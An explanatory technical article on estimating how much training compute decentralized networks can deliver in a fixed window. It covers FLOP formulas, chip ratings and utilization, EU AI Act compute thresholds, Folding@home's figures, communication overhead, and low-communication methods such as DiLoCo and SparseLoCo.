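# Estimating how much compute decentralized training can deliver in a fixed time

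## What is being estimated, and the basic equation

Decentralized training means training one AI model on many separate groups of chips that exchange data over slow links, often the public internet. Large AI companies have usually trained their models inside one data centre, on a network built for the purpose. Since about 2024, several startups, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have trained language models with billions of parameters on machines that are far apart. The models such a network can produce depend on how much arithmetic it completes in its calendar window, the fixed span of days within which the run must start and end. This amount of arithmetic is usually called compute, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, is a measure of speed.

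*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "decentralised" only for runs on compute that a community provides, with no central coordinator, and "distributed" for runs in which a single organisation joins several distant data centres. The same arithmetic works for both, because an estimate of compute depends on the speed of the links, not on who coordinates the run.

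### What a training run does

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is a single number that measures how poor those predictions are. It is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually followed.

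Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), then work back from the loss to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss (the backward pass). The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. The training program uses it to shift all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, which completes one gradient step, and then moves on to the next batch. Big runs take many steps, and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 to train on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million.

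One chip would take far too long to do this, so engineers split each batch among several full copies of the model, called replicas. Each replica computes a gradient from its share of the text, and the replicas average their gradients before updating their weights. Without this averaging, the replicas would diverge into separate models, each trained on a fraction of the text.

Each exchange involves a lot of data because a gradient holds one number for every parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the delay for DeepSeek v3 on a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving one gradient at 32 bits per number would take about eight days, and 235,000 such exchanges would take roughly 5,000 years. Data centres avoid this delay with specialised networking equipment. A decentralized network has such equipment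 only inside each node, which is a group of chips in one place with fast links to each other and slow links to other nodes.

A family of training methods makes these runs possible by having replicas exchange results much less often, which cuts the intensity of communication by as much as a factor of 500, according to Kryś and colleagues. But nodes still spend some time waiting, and a model whose replicas seldom exchange results tends to end with a somewhat higher loss. An estimate that ignores either effect will be too high.

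### Counting from the hardware

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they run:

**compute = nodes × chips per node × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds**

Peak FLOP/s is the speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the chips achieve on average, and it is by far the least certain of the five factors. The other four can be counted or read from a specification.

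Regulators use the same formula. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives it as

**C = N · L · H · U**

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak performance of one chip and U the average utilization over the duration. In one of its worked examples a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI clusters use. With a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, the formula yields about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

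Two provisions in the annex suit decentralized networks well, although the Commission did not write them with such networks in mind. If the chips are of different types, H is a weighted average. If the number of chips changes during the run, as it does when nodes join and leave from week to week, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, defines U as achieved throughput divided by theoretical peak throughput. A chip can be busy every second and still have a utilization well under 100%, because it spends part of each second moving data through its own memory. In a decentralized run, U must also account for the time chips sit idle while the node waits for the network. These losses have different causes and remedies, so it is useful to treat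 U as the product of two factors: model FLOP utilization (MFU), which describes a node while it computes, and compute utilization, the share of clock time in which the node computes at all.

Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 performs close to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that on 8-bit numbers. An estimate has to use the peak for the format the run computes in.

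A single example can carry the whole calculation. Take 100 nodes of eight H100 chips each, joined by links of 1 gigabit per second, that train a model of 35 billion parameters for 100 days. One hundred days are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. With utilization set to 100% for the moment, the total is

100 × 8 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ **6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

That is 1.92 million chip-hours, about five times the Commission's H100 example. The network's rated speed is 7.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The largest active decentralized network that Epoch AI could find in December 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Templar's figure already accounts for losses, so the example network is smaller, though by less than a factor of ten.

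### Counting from the model

A second count needs no information about chips. For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, training takes about

**C ≈ 6 · P · D**

operations, with P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. INTELLECT-1, a model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and saw 1 trillion tokens, which makes 6 × 10²² FLOP.

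The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token in the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all of the work. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives it by counting the operations in each pass. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The backward pass has two matrix products of the same size, which add 2 operations each and bring the total to 6. One gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is used in the gradient step. The other gives the derivative with respect to the layer's input, which is used to continue the calculation in the layer before it.

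The rule appeared in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, who left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of P. The Commission's version uses all parameters. Both versions ignore the compute that the attention mechanism uses to compare tokens with one another. This compute grows, per token, with the length of the text the model reads at once, but ignoring it makes little difference at ordinary lengths. In Erben and colleagues' check of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so for them P must be the number of active parameters, which can be far below the total.

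### Why the two counts should agree

Both formulas count the same operations, one based on the machines that perform them and the other on the model that requires them. The research group EleutherAI therefore combines them as C ≈ τT = 6PD, where τ is the actual combined speed of the chips and T is the training time in seconds.

In the running example, the rated total of 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would train a dense model of 35 billion parameters on about 32.6 trillion tokens, a ceiling that no real network reaches. Suppose the builders expect 40% utilization, and after 100 days the model has trained on 6.5 trillion tokens. The compute calculated from the model's parameters and tokens is then 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the rated total and half of what the builders expected. Nodes may have waited for one another or dropped out, chips may have run slower than planned, or the network may have thrown away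 finished work. The gap gives the size of the loss, but finding the cause requires the logs.

If the model seems to have needed more operations than the chips could have supplied, one of the inputs is probably wrong. The likely errors are using the total parameter count instead of the active one, or using the chips' 16-bit peak throughput for a run that computed in 8 bits.

Erben and colleagues compared the two counts for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail and found that they typically differed by a factor of 1.4, with a wide spread. Agreement is sometimes automatic, because developers usually calculate MFU from the number of tokens processed per second, that is, from 6PD. Putting that MFU into the hardware formula simply gives 6PD again. The comparison is informative only when the utilization figure comes from another source, such as a test run or a similar cluster.

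To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results in the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. A raw count of hardware operations includes this recomputation, but the model-side formula, 6PD, does not. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers need not count it.

### Four amounts that go by one name

"The compute" of a decentralized run can mean any of four quantities, which can differ widely for the same run.

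| Amount | What it is | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated compute | Peak speed × chips × seconds, with no losses deducted | How much hardware does the network have, and for how long? |
| Nominal training compute | Operations that went into training, about 6PD for a dense model | How much training arithmetic did the network perform? |
| Local-equivalent compute | What one well-connected cluster would need to reach the same loss with a model of the same shape | How much of that arithmetic would have been necessary without the slow links? |
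| Quality-adjusted compute | What one cluster would need for the same loss if it could also choose the best model size | How good is the result, in terms of a well-planned ordinary run? |

Each amount is normally smaller than the one above it. The example's 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP are rated compute, and multiplying them by utilization gives nominal compute.

Local-equivalent compute is estimated by comparing losses. Epoch AI interprets one set of experiments as showing that going from one node to eight is "equivalent to a 1.5x decrease in training compute". On that interpretation, eight nodes that perform 6 × 10²² FLOP produce a model that one cluster could have trained with 4 × 10²² FLOP.

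The last deduction is for training a model that is too small for the compute budget. For any budget, one split between parameters and training tokens gives the lowest loss, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls "compute optimal". A decentralized network may be unable to use that split. If every node has to hold a full replica of the model, the memory of one node limits the model's size, however many nodes join. The surplus compute then goes to training that model on more tokens.

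The right amount to estimate depends on the purpose of the estimate. Builders need nominal compute to know whether a planned run will finish in time, and the two lower rows of the table to know whether it is worth starting, since a smaller cluster with good links might produce the same model. Forecasters want to know how capable a model decentralized networks could train, so they need quality-adjusted compute, though they often have to start from a much cruder figure. Epoch AI, for example, multiplied the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, by 100 days. At 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, this gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar in scale to the training of GPT-4. The calculation leaves out the basic equation's utilization factor for training, so its result is closer to rated compute, while the GPT-4 figure is nominal. Kryś and colleagues also cite Folding@home, but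 they warn that its raw speed does not carry over to AI training, and they list precisely estimating the compute such networks could pool as an open task.

### What legal thresholds count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute, measured in nominal terms, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's formula includes utilization, U, so idle hours do not add to the total. It has no term for loss, link speed or the quality of the finished model, and it counts all operations equally whatever their numerical precision. A decentralized run and a single-cluster run that each perform 10²⁵ operations therefore have the same standing under the Act, even if the decentralized run produces a weaker model.

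The compute from every node also counts. The guidelines, which are the Commission's interpretation and not binding law, include any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. If a model is made by merging or averaging weights, they also include the compute used to produce those weights. This closely describes replicas that train separately and then average their results. For models near this threshold, the count also includes some compute outside the main run, such as that used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, but not evaluations or failed experiments.

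Providers may use the hardware formula, the model formula or any other method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. This 30% limit is stricter than the typical factor of 1.4 between the two counts in the comparison by Erben and colleagues. But a provider has its own logs, while an outsider estimating a decentralized run usually has to guess at utilization.

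The Commission describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It prefers this measure because it combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Erben and colleagues add that providers can make the estimate before training begins. For a decentralized run, the proxy overstates capabilities because some of the operations performed only make up for slow links.

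## How fast a node really trains

A chip's peak speed is the calculated number of operations it could complete per second if all its arithmetic circuits were busy in every clock cycle. Actual training speed is well below the peak. Every chip has several peak speeds, so an estimator has to pick the right one before working out how large the gap is.

### Rated speed and number formats

NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists speeds from 26 to 3,958 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). Much of this range comes from differences in number format. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, and the 16-bit format BF16, which is common in training, holds two or three. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second.

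The highest ratings also apply only to tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Without them, the H100 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers.

Many of the speeds on the sheet also have an asterisk. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a documentation page for its computing cluster, these speeds apply "with sparsity" and are half as high without it. Sparsity here means that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so the chip can skip them. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which lack this pattern. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* treats the sparse rating as relevant only to running a finished model.

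The H100 is rated at 989 teraFLOP/s on dense 16-bit matrices. Sparsity and the 8-bit format each double that figure, so the rating is 1,979 for either sparse 16-bit or dense 8-bit matrices, and 3,958 for sparse 8-bit ones. Someone who uses the spec sheet's 1,979 figure for a dense 16-bit run will double the estimate.

Profilers, the programs that count a model's operations, can introduce an error of the same size. Data sheets and the 6PD formula count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but some profilers count the pair as one.

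The table gives ratings per chip in teraFLOP/s.

| Chip | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | Memory | H100-equivalents (16-bit / 8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 1 / 1 |
| H100 PCIe | 756 | 1,513 | 80 GB | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | about 175 GB | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | about 260 GB | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 GB | 4.0 / 8.8 |

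The H100 comes in two versions. The PCIe version fits an ordinary server slot and is about a quarter slower than the SXM version, which the running example uses.

NVIDIA rates a board of eight B200 or B300 chips at 36,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, or 4,500 per chip. Lockwood's reference notes on such hardware list 4,500 as the B300's sparse rating and 2,250 as its dense rating, so the table uses half the published totals. The Rubin figures appear to be dense already. They come from a specification table reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*, and they match the totals NVIDIA gives for a site with 40,000 of the chips.

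### H100-equivalents

Estimates that mix several kinds of chip often convert them to a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same rated speed as one H100:

**H100-equivalents = chips × (dense peak of the chip ÷ dense peak of an H100 in the same format)**

In December 2025, Epoch AI used this unit to estimate the stock of AI hardware at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The estimate covers NVIDIA's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

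A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on the number format. A Rubin chip is worth four H100s in a 16-bit run and almost nine in an 8-bit run, because its designers raised the 8-bit speed much more than the 16-bit speed. The A100, which preceded the H100, has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its value halves when a run moves from 16 bits to 8.

H100-equivalents also don't measure memory. Common training set-ups store about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide each update. The 35-billion-parameter model in the running example therefore needs about 560 GB. It fits on one node of eight H100s, which has 640 GB, with little to spare. One Rubin chip counts as more than eight H100-equivalents at 8 bits, but it has 288 GB and could not hold the same model.

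The gap is more obvious with an old gaming card, the GTX 580, which had 3 GB of memory and a speed of 1.58 teraFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. About 626 of them match the 16-bit rating of one H100. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) calculates that the largest training run these cards could have completed in three months without a steep drop in efficiency was 10²⁶ FLOP, on 16 million cards.

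To fit the model into such small memories, the simulated run splits the main layers of each replica across 16,384 cards. This works only because the simulation assumes ideal conditions and gives every card a link of about a gigabyte per second to other machines. In the running example, by contrast, eight chips share a link of one gigabit per second. Epoch AI notes that consumer cards can still join decentralized networks that divide a model between nodes, but a total in H100-equivalents doesn't show whether a network can divide a model this way.

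Training on chips of different speeds can waste more compute. Suppose 50 nodes run at full speed and 50 at half speed. Their ratings add up to 75 full-speed nodes, and the Commission's weighted average of peak speeds would give the same result. But if every node has to finish the same number of steps before the group can continue, the fast nodes spend half their time waiting, and the network does the work of only 50 full-speed nodes. Builders can recover much of the loss by giving slow nodes smaller batches or fewer steps. Epoch AI considers mixed hardware a solvable engineering problem, but one that takes considerable work.

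### Model FLOP utilization

Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, compares the arithmetic that the model needs with what the chips could perform at their peak. For a dense model with P parameters it is

**MFU = (6 × P × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s)**

Training the 35-billion-parameter model takes 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A node of eight H100s has a rated speed of 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so if it trains on 15,000 tokens per second, its MFU is 40%. Builders can measure its MFU in a short test on a single node.

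An MFU means little without the peak used to calculate it. The same 15,000 tokens per second is an MFU of 20% against the chips' dense 8-bit peak but 10% against their sparse 8-bit peak.

Some developers report hardware FLOP utilization instead of MFU, which also counts the forward-pass work that a node repeats to save memory. If the node repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the 6 that training requires. A node with an MFU of 40% then has a hardware FLOP utilization of 53%. The repeated work doesn't train the model on more tokens, so an estimate of nominal training compute should use MFU.

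Compute utilization is separate from MFU. A node that trains at 40% MFU but spends a tenth of its time waiting for the network averages 36%. For data centres, developers usually calculate published MFU over total running time, so it already includes delays on the internal network. Calculating MFU this way for a decentralized run and then multiplying it by compute utilization counts the waiting time twice. Measuring MFU on a node disconnected from the others avoids this.

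### What large runs have achieved

Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute collects utilization rates from large training runs up to 2022. The lowest is 25%, for OpenAI's GPT-3. Google's GShard reached 39%, and a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximize the rate got between 43% and 52%. Google trained LaMDA at 56.5%, using software whose developers reported rates of up to 62%.

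These runs used chips older than the H100, so they are better evidence of how much utilization varies than of what a node achieves now. The list also doesn't separate MFU from hardware FLOP utilization. If a figure includes a fully repeated forward pass, the MFU is a quarter lower, so 52% would become 39%.

In 2025, the European Commission assumed in its H100 example that chips train at 50% of their peak speed. Epoch AI assumed 30% for a Microsoft data centre that same year, but for training in 8 bits. On chips whose rated speed doubles from 16 bits to 8, 30% of the 8-bit peak equals 60% of the 16-bit peak, so Epoch AI's assumption is more optimistic.

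For 16-bit training on H100s, 40% is a reasonable middle value, but reaching it requires careful engineering. Epoch AI's guide suggests 30% as a default for language models, and cites a subjective estimate of 10% for developers who don't try hard to optimize. Many nodes in a volunteer network may be similarly unoptimized.

### What lowers MFU inside a node

Memory bandwidth is often the main limit. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its memory delivers only 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip must perform about 295 operations for each byte it moves.

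Whether the chip can reach its peak speed depends on the size of the matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, which moves 6n² bytes at two bytes per number. This gives n/3 operations per byte, so the chip reaches its peak only when n is about 900 or more. The large layers of a language model meet this condition if the batch is big enough. But training also includes many steps that perform only a few operations on each number, such as rescaling the output of a layer, and the tensor cores are mostly idle during these steps.

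The 8-bit format makes this worse, since it speeds up the tensor cores but not the memory. Many of the small steps stay in 16 bits or more, so they take as long as before. A run that switches to 8 bits usually gets faster, but by less than the doubling in rated peak, so its MFU against the new peak falls. The imbalance is larger on Rubin, which can do about 800 operations in 8 bits for each byte of memory traffic, compared with about 590 on the H100.

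Communication between a node's chips also takes time. A 35-billion-parameter model does not fit on one H100 during training, so the eight chips hold parts of it and exchange partial results as they work through the layers. Erdil and Besiroglu give 900 gigabytes per second for the links inside an H100 node, and 100 gigabytes per second per chip for the links between nodes in a data centre. In their simulations, it is most efficient to split individual layers only within a node.

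When a model replica fits on one node, its cards can exchange data without using the slower links between nodes. A well-built node in a decentralized network may therefore reach the same model FLOPs utilization (MFU) as in a large cluster, or a slightly higher one. Nodes whose cards lack fast direct links don't have this advantage.

Smaller losses come from the shape of the model, because tensor cores work best when matrix dimensions are multiples of certain numbers, such as 8. Chips may also pause briefly while the node loads data or saves a copy of the model.

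### Why Folding@home's speed does not carry over

Epoch AI's 100-day estimate relies on Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which dates from April 2020. According to a user in *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's forum, this total converts the work of graphics chips (GPUs) into the operations that an ordinary x86 processor, the kind in most PCs, would need for it. Another user in the thread gives the figure as the current total and links to the project's statistics page.

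Folding@home's definitions page, *FLOPS*, explains how the project converts a GPU's native operation count into an x86 equivalent. A GPU calculates an exponential in one native operation, but the project counts it as 20 because it estimates that an x86 processor would need that many. Additions and multiplications count as one operation on either processor. Since functions like the exponential make up about a tenth of the instructions, the converted total is roughly twice the native one.

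The published statistics have the same ratio. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces a table from 25 March that lists 0.77 × 10¹⁸ native FLOP/s and 1.55 × 10¹⁸ converted. Two weeks later, a user in *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (2020) put the totals at 1.18 × 10¹⁸ and 2.36 × 10¹⁸. The peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ therefore corresponds to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ native FLOP/s.

Even the native number is calculated from a count of machines and an assumed speed for each. The project's own paper on its pandemic work, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter et al., 2021), assumes 1.672 native teraFLOP/s for every GPU and 0.0127 for every processor core. Applying these speeds to the devices in the March table gives totals within 3% of those listed, which suggests that the statistics page used nearly the same method.

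The page counted every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, including any that had since left. Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices over three days and found a peak of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ converted FLOP/s. Under their assumptions, that is about 0.53 × 10¹⁸ native FLOP/s, less than a quarter of 2.43 × 10¹⁸. Broekhuijsen reported in *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* that some machines also sat idle because the project could not prepare work fast enough.

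The estimate also needs an upward correction, because the assumed GPU speed is deliberately low, at about a third of what Zimmerman and colleagues give for the GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014. Newer cards with tensor cores would have been faster still at the matrix multiplications that dominate training. Simply deducting a further 60% for MFU would therefore be wrong. Over 100 days, the native figures give 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 50-day count and 4.6 × 10²⁴ with the three-day count, but neither is a reliable measure of what the same machines could have done in training.

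The larger obstacle is that training is a different kind of work from Folding@home's simulations, which are split into units that run independently. A volunteer's machine contacts the server only to receive a unit and to return the result, between tens of minutes and a few days later. A slow machine doesn't delay the others. In training, the replicas must share results to remain copies of the same model, and each machine must hold all or part of a replica. A machine that contributes fully to Folding@home could therefore be of little use for training.

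### The running example at 40% MFU

The 100 nodes of the running example have a rated compute of 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 100 days. At an MFU of 40%, this becomes

6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP × 0.40 ≈ **2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

| MFU | Tokens per second per node | Total over 100 days | Tokens the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,400 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.1 trillion |
| 40% | 15,100 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 13.0 trillion |
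| 50% | 18,800 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 16.3 trillion |

The best case delivers twice as much compute as the worst, with the same chips and roughly the same electricity bill. Testing one node for a few hours would remove most of this uncertainty, provided the other nodes use the same hardware and software. All three totals assume that every node computes continuously for the full 100 days.

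## Time lost to communication

A node in a decentralized network trains for a while, exchanges results with the other nodes, and usually waits until the exchange is over. One cycle of training and exchange is a round, and the times within it determine compute utilization:

**compute utilization = compute time ÷ (compute time + unhidden communication time)**

Communication is hidden if the node keeps training during the transfer. Hidden communication costs no time, so only the rest appears in the formula.

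### The two times in a round

Compute time depends on the node's speed and on the work between two exchanges. If a node takes H training steps per round and processes b tokens in each, then

**compute time = H × 6 × P × b ÷ (F × MFU)**

where P is the number of parameters and F is the node's rated speed. Suppose each node in the running example processes 400,000 tokens per step. This is close to the 393,000 that each participant processed in a large internet run described by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. A step on the 35-billion-parameter model then takes 8.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At an MFU of 40%, a node of eight H100s finishes it in 26.5 seconds.

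Communication time is the amount of data divided by the speed of the link:

**communication time = k × P × q ÷ W**

Here q is the number of bits sent per parameter, and W is the bandwidth in bits per second. k is the number of model-sized updates that pass through one node's link in each direction, which depends on how the nodes compute their average. Latency, the delay before the first bit arrives, adds little time when a transfer lasts minutes.

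The usual method is a ring all-reduce. The nodes form a circle, and each divides its update into as many pieces as there are nodes. In the first pass, every node sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to that piece and sends the sum on. When the pass ends, each node holds the total for one piece. In the second pass, the completed pieces travel around the circle until every node has all of them. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) gives the traffic per node as 2 × (1 − 1/R) updates, where R is the number of nodes. That is 1.75 updates for eight nodes and 1.98 for a hundred, so k hardly changes as the network grows.

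Dividing one time by the other gives the waiting time per second of computing:

**communication time ÷ compute time = k × q × F × MFU ÷ (6 × H × b × W)**

A larger dense model takes longer to send, but each training step takes longer by the same factor, so the fraction of time lost to communication doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Faster chips lower utilization because they shorten the compute time but not the transfer time. Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth than dense ones, since the nodes exchange all the parameters but compute with only the active ones.

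### Why ordinary data parallelism fails over the internet

In ordinary data parallelism the replicas average their gradients after every step, so H is 1. With 16-bit gradients and a ring, each node in the running example would have to send about 1,110 gigabits per step. Each step would then take 26.5 seconds of computing followed by more than 18 minutes of communication at 1 gigabit per second. Utilization would be 2.3%, and the 100 nodes would complete about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days, as much as was used to train INTELLECT-1.

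Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years for DeepSeek v3 uses the same calculation, with 32-bit gradients and a home connection of 60 megabits per second. On that connection, nodes could exchange gradients within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

If the nodes in the running example sent 2 bits per parameter instead of 16, they would still spend more than four-fifths of their time waiting, so they also have to exchange results less often.

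### Training alone for many steps: DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is the most common way to do this. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023, building on older methods in which several copies of a model train separately and then average their weights. A round has six stages:

1. All replicas start from the same weights.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. These are normal training steps, usually with the optimizer AdamW, and no data crosses the slow links.
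3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient, one number per parameter.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients. This is the only exchange between nodes in the round.
5. Every replica applies the average to the starting weights as if it were an ordinary gradient. This outer step normally uses momentum, a running total of earlier averages that keeps the weights moving in a consistent direction.
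6. The replicas now have identical weights again and begin the next round. Each keeps the running averages of its own inner optimizer, which would otherwise add to the traffic.

If θ is the shared starting point and θₘ the weights of replica m after H steps, the pseudo-gradient is Δₘ = θ − θₘ. With M replicas, the outer step uses the average (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.

A pseudo-gradient has as many numbers as a gradient, so each exchange is the same size, but there are H times fewer exchanges. With H at 100 and everything else unchanged, the nodes in the running example would compute for 44 minutes and wait for 18, which raises utilization from 2.3% to 71%. The loss at the end of training is somewhat higher, which reduces local-equivalent compute but not utilization.

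### How much bandwidth a given utilization needs

Charles and colleagues simulated this trade-off for three models, assuming an MFU of 60%. The table gives the bandwidth, in gigabits per second, at which the simulated nodes spend 50% and 95% of their time computing.

| Model | Time per step | Data parallelism (50% / 95%) | DiLoCo, H = 100 (50% / 95%) | DiLoCo, H = 300 (50% / 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
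| 10B dense model | 0.8 s | 105 / 222 | 1.4 / 23 | 0.5 / 9.1 |
| Llama 3 405B | 26 s | 127 / 324 | 2.0 / 34 | 0.7 / 13 |
| DeepSeek v3 671B | 20 s | 324 / 687 | 4.3 / 72 | 1.7 / 28 |

Llama has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest model but needs only slightly more bandwidth, because its steps take 33 times as long. DeepSeek v3 needs much more bandwidth because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

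A node at 50% utilization waits as long as it computes. To reach 95%, it must cut the wait to a nineteenth of its computing time, which requires a link 19 times faster if communication and computation don't overlap. The simulated DiLoCo runs need close to this increase in bandwidth. The data-parallel runs need only about twice the bandwidth to go from 50% to 95%, probably because the simulator sends parts of each gradient while the node is still computing the rest.

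Simulated utilization at home-connection speeds comes from Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on eight workers with one A100 chip each, then calculated utilization in a simulator for slower links. Without any compression, DiLoCo reached these levels:

| Inner steps (H) | 100 Mbit/s | 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
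| 100 | 36% | 53% |
| 500 | 74% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 92% |

The formula reproduces the pattern from a single entry. A utilization of 36% means that a worker waits 1.78 seconds for each second of computing. With five times as many steps per round, the wait falls to 0.36 seconds and utilization rises to 74%. Doubling the bandwidth has the same effect as doubling the number of steps per round, so 500 steps at 200 megabits per second and 1,000 steps at 100 megabits per second both give 85%.

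These percentages measure only time. In the training runs, the model predicted text clearly worse with 500 or 1,000 inner steps than with 100, so a higher H can raise utilization but produce a weaker model.

### Sending fewer bits

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that reduces 32 bits to 8. For each block of parameters, the software takes the range within six standard deviations of the pseudo-gradient's mean and divides it into 256 equal buckets. It sends only the bucket number for each value, along with a short list of the average value in each bucket. The receiving node looks up those averages and adds them in 32 bits, so that rounding errors don't build up as the sums travel around the ring. By exchanging 8-bit values every 100 steps, the nodes sent 400 times less data than they would have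 by exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step.

Sparsification sends only some of the numbers in each pseudo-gradient. The top-k version sends the k largest values in each block. Discarding the rest permanently would lose many small changes that point the same way over many rounds. With error feedback, each node instead saves what it didn't send and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient, so small recurring changes accumulate until they are large enough to send.

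Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combine DiLoCo's rare exchanges with both kinds of compression in a method named SparseLoCo. At each exchange a replica

- multiplies its store of unsent changes by 0.95 and adds the new pseudo-gradient;
- selects the largest values in each block of 4,096 and rounds them to 2 bits;
- sends the rounded values and subtracts them from the store.

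The replicas then average what they receive and update their weights without DiLoCo's outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues found that the store of unsent changes has much of the same effect as momentum in DiLoCo.

In their experiments on a model of 512 million parameters, ordinary data parallelism exchanged 1.02 gigabytes 2,445 times, or about 2,500 gigabytes for each replica. DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers and 15 inner steps exchanged 512 megabytes 163 times, for a total of 84 gigabytes. SparseLoCo sent 17 megabytes each time, for a total of less than 3 gigabytes, and its compression added only 0.03% to the computation.

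Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model that Covenant AI trained with SparseLoCo, used a still sparser setting. From each block of 4,096 values, a node sent the largest 64, one value in 64. Each took 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position in the block, since 2¹² is 4,096. The cost per parameter was therefore

14 bits ÷ 64 ≈ **0.22 bits**

Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of 146, which is 32 bits divided by this figure. Compared with an update that uses 8-bit numbers, the ratio is only 37.

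Most of the data now consists of positions, not values. In theory, 7.36 bits per position would be enough, which would shrink the update by a third. Lidin and colleagues decided that a coding scheme close to this limit was too slow to be worthwhile, but Sarfi and colleagues later described one that comes close at similar settings and takes very little time.

### Averaging in a ring or downloading every update

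Sparse updates are awkward to average in a ring because each node selects different positions, so the partial sums gain non-zero entries and grow as they pass from node to node. Covenant-72B's participants avoided this by uploading their compressed updates to cloud storage. Each participant then downloaded all the updates and averaged them locally.

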